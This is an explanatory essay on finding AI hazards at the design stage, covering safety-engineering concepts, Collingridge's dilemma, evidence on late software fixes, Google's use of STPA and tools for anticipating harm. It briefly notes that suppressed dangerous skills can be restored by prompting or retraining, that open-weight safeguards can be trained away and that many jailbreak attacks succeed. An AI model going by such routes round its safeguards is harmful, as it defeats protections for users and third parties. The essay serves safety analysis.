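# Identifying AI Risks Early and Designing Safeguards Before Harm Occurs

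## The argument for finding hazards at the design stage

Early hazard identification means looking for ways a system could cause harm while its developers are still deciding what it is for, what data it will learn from, how to build it and who will oversee it. Engineers of chemical plants, aircraft and machinery have done this for decades. Many AI developers, safety researchers and regulators now want the same for AI because they believe preventing harm is cheaper and more effective than repairing a system after release.

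The terms harm, hazard, risk and safeguard come from safety engineering. Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. A parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a small child, the chatbot states an adult dose, and the child falls ill. The illness is a *harm*, which means actual damage to people, property, rights or institutions. A *hazard* is a condition of the system that makes harm possible. Here, the hazard is that the chatbot can state doses without first establishing the patient's age, and it existed before any parent asked a question. *Risk* combines how likely the hazard is to cause harm with how severe the harm would be. A *safeguard* is any measure that removes the hazard, makes harm less likely or limits the damage.

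In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) uses the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state of the system that leads to an accident when outside conditions are at their worst. This definition helps designers focus on what they can control, such as whether the chatbot gives doses at all, rather than on how tired parents are. Dobbe also insists that the "system" includes more than the AI model. His example is software that predicts crime. Even if engineers correct the bias in its outputs, officers may still use those outputs to make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already over-police. The arrest records then become training data for the next version. A hazard analysis (a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm) would miss this loop if it examined only the model.

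### What each stage of development fixes

Some hazards arise when a team decides what the system should do and for whom. *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), a study of how companies choose among ideas for AI products, describes a growing recognition among researchers that certain ethical problems come from how a team frames its task. Better engineering does not remove these problems, because the team would have to build something else. If the pharmacy sets out to replace its telephone pharmacist, refining the chatbot will not turn it into a tool that helps customers reach a pharmacist. Changing the purpose takes almost no work in the first week, but a year later it means throwing away most of what the team has built.

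Developers then collect and clean data. They can filter out harmful material, remove duplicates and record where each item came from. Until pretraining begins, they can revise all of this fairly cheaply. Pretraining is the first and most expensive phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, images or other material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. What the model learns is spread across its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so developers cannot simply delete a particular piece of it afterwards. To correct a bad data choice, they must train the model again or try to suppress the result.

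Developers suppress dangerous skills during post-training, the later and cheaper training that shapes how a pretrained model behaves, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer. They alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specification, so they can reverse most decisions made at this stage, but other people can reverse them too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for making a model "unlearn" a dangerous skill suppress it in most situations, but that hostile users can easily bring it back through prompting or further training.

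Pre-release tests, which developers run on a finished or nearly finished model, fix little by themselves. They matter because they happen at the last point when developers still have every option, including not releasing the model. But Ziosi and colleagues note that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses, regularly fails to find problems before deployment. The boundary between testing and deployment is also less clear than it seems, because companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them to the public.

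The largest irreversible choice comes at release, when a developer decides whether to publish a model's parameters, or weights. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, and its developer cannot recall the copies, see what people do with them or stop a user from training the safeguards away. A *hosted* model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can change it, add a filter, watch for misuse or withdraw it. None of these measures can undo earlier harm, so correcting a chatbot after a parent has followed its advice and given a child the wrong dose can help only other children.

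A provider can still technically change a hosted model once it is in operation, but large changes become more disruptive as other businesses connect their products to the model and staff arrange their work around it.

In practice the stages overlap, and different companies often handle different stages. The pharmacy probably rents a model that another firm trained, so its own design stage starts after pretraining. It can still choose the chatbot's purpose, its permissions and the people who supervise it, but it has no say over the training data.

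### Four claims that can fail separately

The case for early work contains at least four claims, though people often present it as the single idea that prevention is better than cure. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others.

The argument assumes, first, that developers can foresee the hazards that matter. If they cannot, a team may use the design stage, when changes are easy, to guard against an imagined danger and leave the real one unexamined.

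Fixing hazards early may also save money. Software engineers have long drawn a curve in which a fix costs more the later it is made. Even if the curve is steep, acting early can cost more overall, because a developer who does so pays to fix every suspected hazard, while one who waits pays only for those that turn out to be real. Suppose that a late repair costs ten times as much as an early one, and that one suspected hazard in twenty ever causes trouble. Twenty early fixes then cost twice as much as the single late repair. But the curve leaves out the harm that occurs before the repair, which can still justify acting early. For a hosted model, a late fix might even cost less than an early one, if filtering the model's answers is cheaper than sifting an enormous training set beforehand.

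An early change may be easy to make but still weak, so its effectiveness needs separate evidence. Ziosi and colleagues describe emerging results suggesting that data filtering may robustly prevent a model from learning complex subjects in science and engineering, but seems not to robustly prevent simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Early data work could therefore be the best safeguard against one hazard and a poor one against another in the same model. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* repository lists 2,206 proposed measures from 47 frameworks, sorted by the stage at which someone should apply them, among other things, but it has no data on which measures organisations use or how well they work.

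The last claim is that some harms are permanent. A developer may reasonably wait for complaints about a film recommender, since a bad recommendation only wastes an evening. But a death cannot be undone, and a developer cannot patch model weights that thousands of people have copied. For harms like these, permanence is the main reason to act early, because even expensive and imperfect prevention is better than having no remedy, though someone must still foresee the harm. If a harm can be repaired, the case for acting early has to rest on cost and effectiveness.

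### Inherently safer design and the hierarchy of controls

The best-known statement of the idea is "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", a 1978 paper by the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz on the lessons of the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England. Kletz proposed keeping less of a dangerous substance, where other engineers would surround it with protective equipment. Chemical engineers now call the broader approach *inherently safer design*, with "safer" because no plant is perfectly safe, and they usually list four methods. A designer can minimise the quantity of hazardous material, for example by working in smaller batches; substitute something milder, such as detergent and water for a flammable solvent; moderate the conditions, for example by storing a substance as a cold liquid instead of a gas under pressure; or simplify the process so that it needs fewer add-on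 protections. Designers have the most scope to use all four during research and concept design. After that, the scope shrinks and each change costs more.

Prevention through design applies the same thinking to workplaces and buildings. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health launched an initiative under that name in 2007, and British law has required construction designers to consider safety since 1995. The death rate in British construction has fallen considerably since then, although the law is only one of several possible causes.

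Both traditions rely on the *hierarchy of controls*, which ranks safeguards by how dependable they are. The most dependable is eliminating the hazard, followed by substituting something less dangerous, engineering controls such as barriers that separate people from the hazard, administrative controls such as training and procedures, and finally protective equipment that people wear. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writing safety standards, uses a shorter version with three steps: safe design, then guards, then information for the user. According to Ziosi and colleagues, safe design comes first because a protective feature that is part of the product will probably keep working, whereas guards can fail or people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions. The machinery standard EN ISO 12100 has the same three steps. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing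 AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) illustrates safe design with a less powerful engine, which limits how fast a machine's parts can move and so how badly they can hurt someone.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies this order to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, but says that developers will often be unable to eliminate a hazard and must then reduce its likelihood or severity. Four common AI safeguards show how far the order applies to AI.

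Data filtering ranks closest to the top. A model that never learned a dangerous procedure resembles a plant that never stored a hazardous chemical. The comparison is loose because a filter always lets some dangerous material through and removes some that is harmless, whereas a tank can be completely empty. Whether a text is dangerous may also depend on its context.

Technical limits are mostly guards. The pharmacy could add a program that blocks any answer containing a dose. Such filters make mistakes, and people attack them along with the model's own trained refusals. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Some technical limits rank higher because they come much closer to eliminating the hazard. If the chatbot has no connection to the prescription system, users cannot make it alter a prescription, however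 they word the request.

Human oversight means that a person can monitor a system and correct, override or stop it. Because it depends on someone's attention, it resembles an administrative control and so ranks low, although the European Commission gave it a prominent place in its 2021 proposal for an AI law. The classification is only approximate, because design largely determines how well the person can do the job. Dobbe describes a 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla's Autopilot did not brake for a truck crossing the highway and the driver died. Tesla's first statement stressed that drivers must stay engaged, but US investigators found that the car's design had permitted long periods of disengagement. Warning lights and stop buttons are engineering controls, and a supervisor without these, or without time to use them, offers little protection.

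User warnings come last because a line under the chat window advising customers to check with a pharmacist leaves the hazard unchanged. Information can do more when it goes to another developer. If the firm that trained the model tells the pharmacy that the model handles children's doses badly, the pharmacy can design around the weakness.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The main objection to this argument came from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are plain, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how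 people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now the effects are obvious, but so much depends on the car that change is hard.

Collingridge thus accepts the claim, made in the case for early work, that early changes are easy, but he denies that anyone can know which ones to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem for governments, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting too soon may produce useless or harmful rules, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

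Collingridge's own answer to the dilemma was to keep decisions correctable, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then fix it at little expense. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) sets out the resulting advice, which is that developers should keep several options open, prefer many small units to a few large ones, and choose low fixed costs when they cannot tell what a remedy would cost. For AI, that would favour hosting models over releasing their weights, gradual over sudden release, and filters that a developer can replace without retraining the model. Pretraining fits the advice badly, because training a leading model shows all of Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

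Keeping a technology easy to correct also costs money, and Croy doubts that Collingridge can say how much to spend. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, because nobody knew the fumes would need monitoring. Without some ability to predict, the advice to stay flexible therefore gives little guidance. Croy concludes that foresight comes in degrees, and that a developer with only a little should pursue a variety of designs and make sure some of them are easy to correct.

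Some kinds of harm are easier to foresee than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that new technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm, and that governments have managed those risks comparatively well. For example, any pharmacist could have predicted that a chatbot might cause an overdose by giving the wrong dose. Prediction is harder when the mechanism is not yet known, as was the case before chemists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, or when the harm depends on how people behave once they have the technology. It is also hard when one name covers a loose collection of capabilities, and the article lists artificial intelligence as an example.

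The same article argues that systems can be kept reasonably safe even when people are poor at foreseeing hazards. It attributes the good safety records of civil aviation and nuclear power partly to technically competent organisations that run the systems and build in several layers of protection, so that one failure does not become a catastrophe. A few companies running hosted models could in principle do the same, but nobody could impose such layers on weights stored on thousands of private computers.

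Whether early work is worthwhile therefore has to be judged system by system. The judgment depends on what the makers could have known before they built the system, and which safeguard that knowledge made possible. It also depends on how much harm and engineering work resulted if they left the repair until later, and on what early work missed even when someone did it carefully.

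## Software defects: does a late fix cost more?

Software engineers have measured the cost of late fixes since the 1970s, so their field offers the best test of the claim that early fixes save money. The best-known measurements come from Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American defence contractor TRW, who published them in a 1976 article and in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Textbooks and lecturers have copied his chart of the results ever since.

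### Boehm's curve

The chart shows the relative cost of correcting an error, depending on the phase in which someone finds it. The phases run from requirements, where developers write down what the program must do, through design, coding and testing to everyday operation. In large projects, the cost rises about a hundredfold from the first phase to the last.

Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, explains that a late fix costs more because later work builds on the mistake. Suppose the requirements for a billing program mention only one currency, and the customer needs two. While the mistake exists only in the requirements document, someone can correct it in a minute. By the time testers notice it, the database, invoices, test cases and user manual all assume a single currency, and the team must rework and retest each of them. Boehm adds that in large systems people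 make most errors before coding begins. A team that leaves its checking until the end will therefore find many errors that are expensive to fix.

Boehm's figures came from large systems at TRW, IBM, GTE and Bell Labs, and he never thought the ratio of late to early fix costs was the same everywhere. In his data for small projects, the cost of a fix rose less steeply with delay. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times as expensive as one during requirements and design, and said they had added "often" deliberately. For small, noncritical systems, they put the ratio closer to five. They also thought good architecture could lower it considerably, even in large critical systems, by confining most fixes to small, separate modules.

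The largest ratios come from aerospace. In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004) at NASA's Johnson Space Center estimated costs for systems that combine hardware and software, such as a large spacecraft or a military aircraft. If correcting a requirements error immediately costs 1 unit, they estimated that correcting it later costs 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during building, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation. The top of that last range is about fifty times the bottom, so it is of little use for planning. One of the three methods behind the estimates also relied on a hypothetical project.

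### Minutes per defect in 171 projects

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested the idea that an issue becomes very much harder to resolve the longer it stays in a system, which they named the *delayed issue effect*. By "very much" they meant that the effort in a late phase exceeds the effort in all the earlier phases combined.

First they traced other writers' evidence to its source. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book or his related work, including the citations in popular sources that had themselves been cited more than 14,500 times in total. They also checked a table in the NASA paper that listed nine references as studies of error costs. Only Boehm's book contained real project data. Several of the others were made-up examples, and one had no entry in the bibliography. Even so, professional programmers in a small survey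 agreed more with the statement that requirements errors cost most to fix in production than with any of ten other supposed laws of software engineering.

For their own test, Menzies and colleagues used records from 171 commercial projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. All the teams followed the Team Software Process, a method from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where two of the paper's four authors worked. Developers using this method time their work with a stopwatch tool and log every defect that survives the phase in which it arose, noting where it came from and where they removed it.

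The researchers calculated the time per defect by dividing the total time people spent on a review, inspection or test by the number of defects they dealt with. If three people spend half an hour inspecting a design and resolve nine defects, each defect counts as ten minutes. The figure includes noticing the error, preparing the fix and checking it. When a long test session turns up only a few defects, this method overstates the time each one took, which would tend to make late fixes look slower than they are.

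The table gives median times in minutes. The first check is the earliest review or inspection with enough data. Unit tests check single pieces of a program, integration tests check the pieces together, system tests check the whole program, and acceptance tests involve its users. A dash means the researchers had fewer than 30 cases or reported no figure.

| Origin of the mistake | First check | Unit test | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
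|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 | – |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 | – |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

Only one increase passed the researchers' statistical tests, which screened out differences that were trivially small or could easily be due to chance. The median time to resolve planning mistakes tripled, from 8 minutes in a requirements review to 24 in unit testing. A few very slow fixes barely affect a median, so the researchers also looked at the 90th percentile, the time that only the slowest tenth of fixes exceeded. The largest increase there was also threefold, from 42 minutes to 126, for requirements errors that lasted until system testing.

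Boehm's reasoning predicts the biggest effect for requirements errors, and their median fix time did rise from 13 minutes to 33 in integration testing. Statistical tests could not distinguish this rise from chance because fix times varied so much. For requirements errors that developers removed in system testing, the middle half of fix times spanned 108 minutes. With this much variation, the tests could easily miss a moderate increase, but not a hundredfold one.

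### Where the result applies

The projects were small, with medians of six people, 61 days and about 4,200 lines of code added or changed. Boehm had already said that the curve is flatter for small projects, so his account and these results conflict less than they seem. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may still exist in very large or architecturally complex systems. They had too few projects of any one type to test subgroups.

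The teams also shared a development method, the Team Software Process, in which they review their own work and then inspect each other's. They removed 44 per cent of their defects before coding started. We cannot learn from their records what late repair costs a team that skips these reviews and inspections. The researchers do not extend their findings to projects that use other methods, and they did not grade defects by severity. About a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation.

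The records stop at delivery, which is their most serious gap for anyone interested in repair after release. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep increases well before delivery, so some sign of the effect should have appeared in their data. That is a fair answer to Boehm's chart, but some costs begin only at delivery, such as getting the fix to customers and dealing with any damage the defect has already done. Menzies and colleagues cite a 1995 report from the telecoms company Nortel, which found that patching software in the field cost far more than fixing it during system testing.

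Other older studies also found large increases. At a workshop on software defects, participants from Toshiba and IBM said that in large projects a defect cost 137 and 117 times as much after delivery as it did early on, but they did not supply the raw figures. By contrast, certain non-critical defects at the Johnson Space Center took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. In a missile defence system with a million lines of code, design changes took only about twice the effort of later changes. Boehm attributed this to the developers' early work on the architecture, so a flat curve may result from careful design. In *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering*, Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues (2020) counted five papers with data for the effect and five against. The high ratios come mostly from large systems and from repairs after delivery, neither of which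 the 171 projects covered.

The software analyst Derek Jones later examined 7,503 fixes from a single large avionics project in *Time-to-fix when mistake discovered in a later project phase* (2020), a post on his blog Shape of Code. Mistakes did take longer to fix when more phases had passed before they were discovered, but the number of phases explained only 6 per cent of the variation in fix time. Who did the fixing mattered more, since the slowest people took about twice as long as the fastest. This is weaker support than an independent replication would be, because the records come from teams using the same Team Software Process and from the same repository that supplied the 171 projects (Jones and Nichols, 2021, *The CESAW dataset*).

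Teachers of software engineering have drawn opposite conclusions. Wilson (2021), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, a review of the 2016 paper, says he taught Boehm's curve for over twenty years and now considers it wrong. Berry (2022), in the lecture slides *Programming During RE*, still says that a fix after delivery costs two orders of magnitude more than one at the requirements stage. Both go further than the evidence, because nobody has shown that late repairs are cheap once customers have the software, and the hundredfold figure was only a rough one for large systems.

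### When an early review pays

Even an accurate curve would leave out the cost of finding mistakes. Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) points out that finding a mistake early can cost more than finding it late. People who will not read a requirements document may be willing to try a running program, and some coding mistakes show up only when the parts are put together. But looking early sometimes adds very little cost. Nichols found that tools which scan source code for errors did not slow initial development, because developers used them to find and fix problems much faster than they would have in testing.

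A simple calculation brings these costs together. Let R be the cost of a review and p the chance that it prevents a real problem. Fixing the problem early costs E. Without the review, the developer would later pay L for the repair, and the problem would meanwhile do harm worth H. The review may also raise a false alarm, with chance q, and lead the team to spend F on a safeguard that it did not need. On average the review pays if

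p(L + H − E) > R + qF

The left side is the average saving from problems the review prevents. The right side is the cost of the review, including the work it wastes. Problems the review misses cost the same with or without it, so they appear on neither side.

The pharmacy chain from the earlier example is considering a design review that would cost $20,000 (all figures here are invented for illustration). It thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the design contains a serious flaw and a 60 per cent chance that reviewers would catch such a flaw, so p is 0.15. An early fix would cost $5,000 and a late one $50,000. The chance of a false alarm is 30 per cent, and acting on one would waste $10,000.

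Suppose first that the chatbot only tells customers when shops are open. A wrong answer wastes a trip, so the pharmacy treats H as zero. The review would save an average of 0.15 × $45,000, or $6,750, in repairs, but the review and its false alarms cost $23,000. The pharmacy would do better to skip the review and fix the chatbot if customers complain, even though a late repair costs ten times as much as an early one. Repair savings alone would justify the review only if a late fix cost at least about 32 times as much as an early one. The review would easily pay for itself at Boehm's hundredfold ratio, but it would save an average of only $1,500 in repairs at the threefold ratio for planning mistakes.

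Now suppose the chatbot gives advice on medicines. The pharmacy estimates a one-in-ten chance that the flaw would cause a poisoning if it reached customers, and it values that harm at $4 million, so H is $400,000. With the other figures unchanged, the average saving rises to 0.15 × $445,000, or $66,750, which is nearly three times the cost. Any H above about $108,000 would justify the cost, so the pharmacy can decide without putting a precise value on a poisoning.

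But the family suffers most of that harm, while the pharmacy pays for the review. If the pharmacy counts only its own spending, it will treat the second chatbot like the first and skip the review. Companies do bear part of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers. Boehm and Basili describe a commercial billing system in which such losses, together with wasted staff time, roughly equal the cost of developing and maintaining the software. By their figures, highly dependable software costs about 50 per cent more to develop, but for a system like this, undependable software costs its owner roughly three times as much overall.

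### Trained models compared with ordinary programs

All of these measurements are of conventional software and engineered systems, so none gives a ratio for a trained model. They can still help show which terms in the calculation change.

Retraining can make L very large, since undoing a bad choice of training data may mean repeating pretraining. Menzies and colleagues allow for a similar case in the basic architecture of an aircraft carrier, where early mistakes may be too expensive to change. But a developer can often avoid retraining by blocking certain answers or returning a hosted model to its previous version. The expense of retraining therefore strengthens the case for early work mainly when these cheaper repairs fail.

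A hosted model resembles online software, which Menzies and colleagues mention as one reason the old curve may have flattened. They note that Facebook could send out a new version of its entire program every day, in 30 minutes. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs, may also make it cheaper to repair the ordinary software around a model, but they don't make pretraining cheaper to repeat.

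A late fix can cost more, however, when nobody can recall the copies already in use. In a comment under his 2021 post, Jones notes that updating a device without the right connection is extremely expensive, because the customer has to send it back or a technician has to visit. Published model weights are even harder to fix, because someone who downloaded a model to misuse it will keep the old copy, whereas the owner of a faulty device usually wants it repaired. No amount spent on L can repair every copy, and H keeps growing after the developer has fixed its own version.

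Harm to third parties also raises H. Many AI systems can harm people who may never have chosen to use them, as can medical and avionics software. Comparing repair bills will therefore understate the value of early work on any system that can hurt people outside the company.

The weakest point in the comparison is p, the share of flaws that a review catches. Boehm and Basili report that peer reviews catch about 60 per cent of software defects, with a range of 31 to 93 per cent across studies. Software reviewers can usually check the work against a specification. People who review an AI system before training have no finished behaviour to inspect, and no specification lists everything the model might say, so they may miss more hazards and raise more false alarms. In the invented example, the review of the medicine chatbot is no longer worthwhile if reviewers would catch fewer than about one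 in five of the serious flaws.

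## Google's hazard analysis: finding failures from a design

Before an AI system is trained, reviewers can examine the plan for what it will control and what information it will receive. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in such a plan. It builds on Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 2000s, and safety engineers in aerospace, nuclear power and medicine have used it for more than ten years. In *STPA for Software Systems*, a talk at a conference of engineers, Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) said that Google first used STPA in 2020 and that analysts can run it with only a design document.

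Leveson treats accidents as failures of control, because a system can do harm even when every part works as its designers intended. Engineers often explain an accident instead as a chain of failures, in which one broken part causes problems in the next.

### The steps of STPA

Analysts first list the *losses*, outcomes that the people affected cannot accept, such as an injury or a breach of privacy. Then they name the hazards that could lead to each loss. A system can stay in a hazardous state for weeks before a loss occurs, which gives people time to notice and correct it.

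The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. A *controller*, which may be a person, a team or a program, takes *control actions* that change some process and receives *feedback* about the state of that process. In a heated house, the thermostat is a controller, switching the boiler on is a control action, and the temperature reading is feedback. The diagram leaves out most of the technical detail. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a typical diagram of a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, although the software may have millions of lines of code.

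Analysts then ask four questions about each control action. Could it be unsafe to leave the action out, as when a thermostat fails to start the boiler during a frost? Could it be unsafe to take the action, or to take it wrongly, as when the thermostat starts a boiler with no water in it? Could the action come at the wrong time, such as after the pipes have frozen? Could it stop too soon, or go on so long that the boiler overheats? Each "yes" identifies an *unsafe control action*, which analysts reverse to get a safety requirement, such as "the thermostat must not start an empty boiler."

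Finally, the analysts trace how each unsafe action could come about. The controller may make a bad decision even when its information is good, or its feedback may be wrong, late or missing. A correct command may also fail to arrive, or the process may not respond to it properly. The cause determines where a safeguard should go, since a better thermostat will not help if the thermometer is broken.

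### The quota tool and the 2021 outage

Google's main published example comes from *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024), an article for the computing association USENIX. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping Google's services running. Each internal service has a quota of computing resources. A program called the quota rightsizer monitors how much each service uses and reduces the quotas of those that consistently use less than their limit, to avoid waste.

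Here the loss is an outage, and the hazard is that an important service has fewer resources than it needs. The rightsizer is the controller, and its control action is to reduce a quota. Asking the second of the four questions reveals that the rightsizer might cut a quota below what the service needs. Falzone and Sloss state the opposite as a requirement, that the rightsizer must not reduce a quota below what the service currently needs.

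They then looked for ways the rightsizer could break this rule. Google's engineers had worked hard on the calculation that adjusts quotas, but they understood less about the usage reading that goes into it. Complicated code produced that reading by combining results from several data collectors. If the reading was too low, the rightsizer would work as designed and shrink the quota to match.

In 2021 the rightsizer received a false reading for a critical service and calculated a quota far below the service's real use. As a safeguard, the system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in if the new quota was wrong, but it never notified anyone that a reduction was pending. The system then applied the reduction and caused a significant outage.

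Holthaus describes what seems to be the same outage, with a 30-day delay that gave people time to intervene. Holthaus says there were signs of the coming change, but no engineer was monitoring them, so people had no reason to step in.

Google's report on a large outage in December 2020, quoted by SecurityWeek, describes a very similar sequence. Engineers had moved the service that handles login credentials to a new quota system, but parts of the old system remained and reported the service's usage as zero. When a grace period expired, automated systems cut the quota. Google already had checks against unintended quota changes, but none covered a reading of zero for a single service. This may be the same event, although Falzone and Sloss give a different year and do not name the service.

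The requirement about quotas would not have prevented the outage by itself, because the rightsizer met it according to the only usage reading it had. Tracing the cause leads to two narrower requirements. The system should check a low usage reading against an independent measurement before it cuts a quota, and it should alert a service's owners to any pending cut while they can still stop it. Falzone and Sloss do not list the changes Google made, but they say that many of the possible improvements concerned feedback and that some involved redesigning parts of the system that had seemed unrelated.

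### A flaw in a system that did not yet exist

Anyone analysing a past outage already knows which scenario to look for. The quota example therefore illustrates the method well, but it is poor evidence that analysts would have found the flaw beforehand. Google's other published example is better evidence because the system did not yet exist when analysts studied it.

The planned program would receive a file of current road closures, compare it with the previous file, and add any new closures to Google Maps. Suppose Monday's file contains a new closure on 25th Street, but the program fails to add it to the map. Tuesday's file lists the closure too, so the program finds no difference between the files and never tries again. Google Maps then sends drivers down a street that is closed for a parade. The designers had assumed that the previous file always matched the map. Once someone notices this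 assumption, it is fairly easy to see that the program should compare each new file with the map itself.

In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein says that everyone who looked at the design had approved it. He then asked the developers for an hour and a half of their time, and together they found about three gaps. Klein and colleagues say the STPA work took 26 engineer-hours, and they estimate that repairs would have taken months if the flaws had surfaced in operation.

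Falzone and Sloss report that Google has analysed some of its most complex systems, taking "engineer-weeks" for each, and found hundreds of scenarios with a wide range of impacts. This is a company's account of a method it has adopted and wants others to adopt. Falzone and Sloss do not report the number of false alarms, compare the method with an ordinary design review, or say how often systems failed after engineers had analysed them. In June 2025 an invalid automated quota update caused Google's systems to reject outside requests around the world, according to a company statement in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. It is unclear from the statement whether anyone had applied STPA to that system.

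The method also takes skill. Google ran a three-day workshop, and Holthaus reports that only about half the people who registered attended. Those who attended enjoyed it, but most never tried STPA on their own systems.

### Applying the methods to machine learning

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method, from the 1940s. Analysts list each step of a process and the ways it can fail, then score every failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it would be to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a priority number. For example, if a filter might miss some sexual images, and that failure scores 8 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 4 for difficulty of detection, its priority number is 160. Analysts using STPA don't score failures this way, and they look more closely at how people and components interact.

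In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried both methods on text-to-image models. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop, evaluate or release such models. They then used each method to analyse how a team prepares training data, how it combines the model with filters in a product, and how artists use the result. Each of the six analyses took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours.

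For the data preparation, FMEA identified 22 possible failures, 12 of them with clear social or ethical consequences. STPA identified 22 unsafe control actions. Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove foreign-language text might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the model could serve artists from those groups badly. STPA also identified a problem in which the people responsible for ethics deliver their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

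The researchers found all this without detailed knowledge of any model, which is encouraging for work at the design stage. But they call their analysis a proof of concept. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they did not test whether the failures they listed ever happened.

In a later study, *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems, including a Dutch system that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Officially, the doctor makes the decision and the software only advises. But if the hospital requires doctors to follow the warnings, the software in effect controls the doctor, and the diagram has to change. The researchers also found that one team often trains a model on data that another team collected earlier, with no feedback between the two.

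### Tools that help developers imagine harm

Many developers will never learn STPA, so researchers have built simpler tools. One of them, *Farsight* (2024), uses a language model to suggest how people might use a planned AI application, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. It also shows news reports of related incidents.

Farsight's creators tested it on 42 people who build AI prototypes, most of whom had little experience of this kind of work. Each participant spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from a program that summarises emails. They then practised on a different application with one of three aids: Farsight, a lighter version of Farsight, or a written guide based on existing resources. Afterwards they worked without help again, on a program that summarises articles. Those who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on average than they had the first time, and those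 who had used the lighter version listed 3 more. The average for the written guide group barely changed.

Longer lists are useful only if they include harms that matter. Seven raters scored the study's 989 harms for likelihood and severity, and the average scores did not change significantly after people used any of the tools. But the raters barely agreed. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real change in quality.

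Participants found the incident reports less useful than Farsight's other features, partly because some had little to do with their application. *RiskLens* (2026) addresses this by ranking past incidents according to the planned product's technical features, operation and users. Another tool, *RiskRAG* (2025), writes risk reports for existing models. In a preliminary study, 50 developers rated its reports higher on every measure than ordinary model cards, which are short documents that describe a model and its limits. These ratings don't show whether the reports help developers prevent more harm.

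### Comparing predictions with incidents

A better test of foresight is to compare the harms people predict with the harms that later occur. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected 64,116 model cards with sections on risk from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They compared the risks in these cards with a repository of risks from academic and industry frameworks, and with 869 incidents from a public database. The table shows what share of each source fell into each of four categories.

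| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | – | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | – | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |

Developers foresaw the kinds of harm behind about half of the incidents. Their largest gap was malicious use, especially fraud and scams. Some of that gap may come from the sources, since the incident database is built from news reports, which are more likely to cover a scam with a faked video than a slow loss of privacy. Developers also copy each other's risk sections, 96 per cent of which were exact duplicates. The study compares overall shares, so it cannot show whether the developers of a particular model foresaw the harm that model caused.

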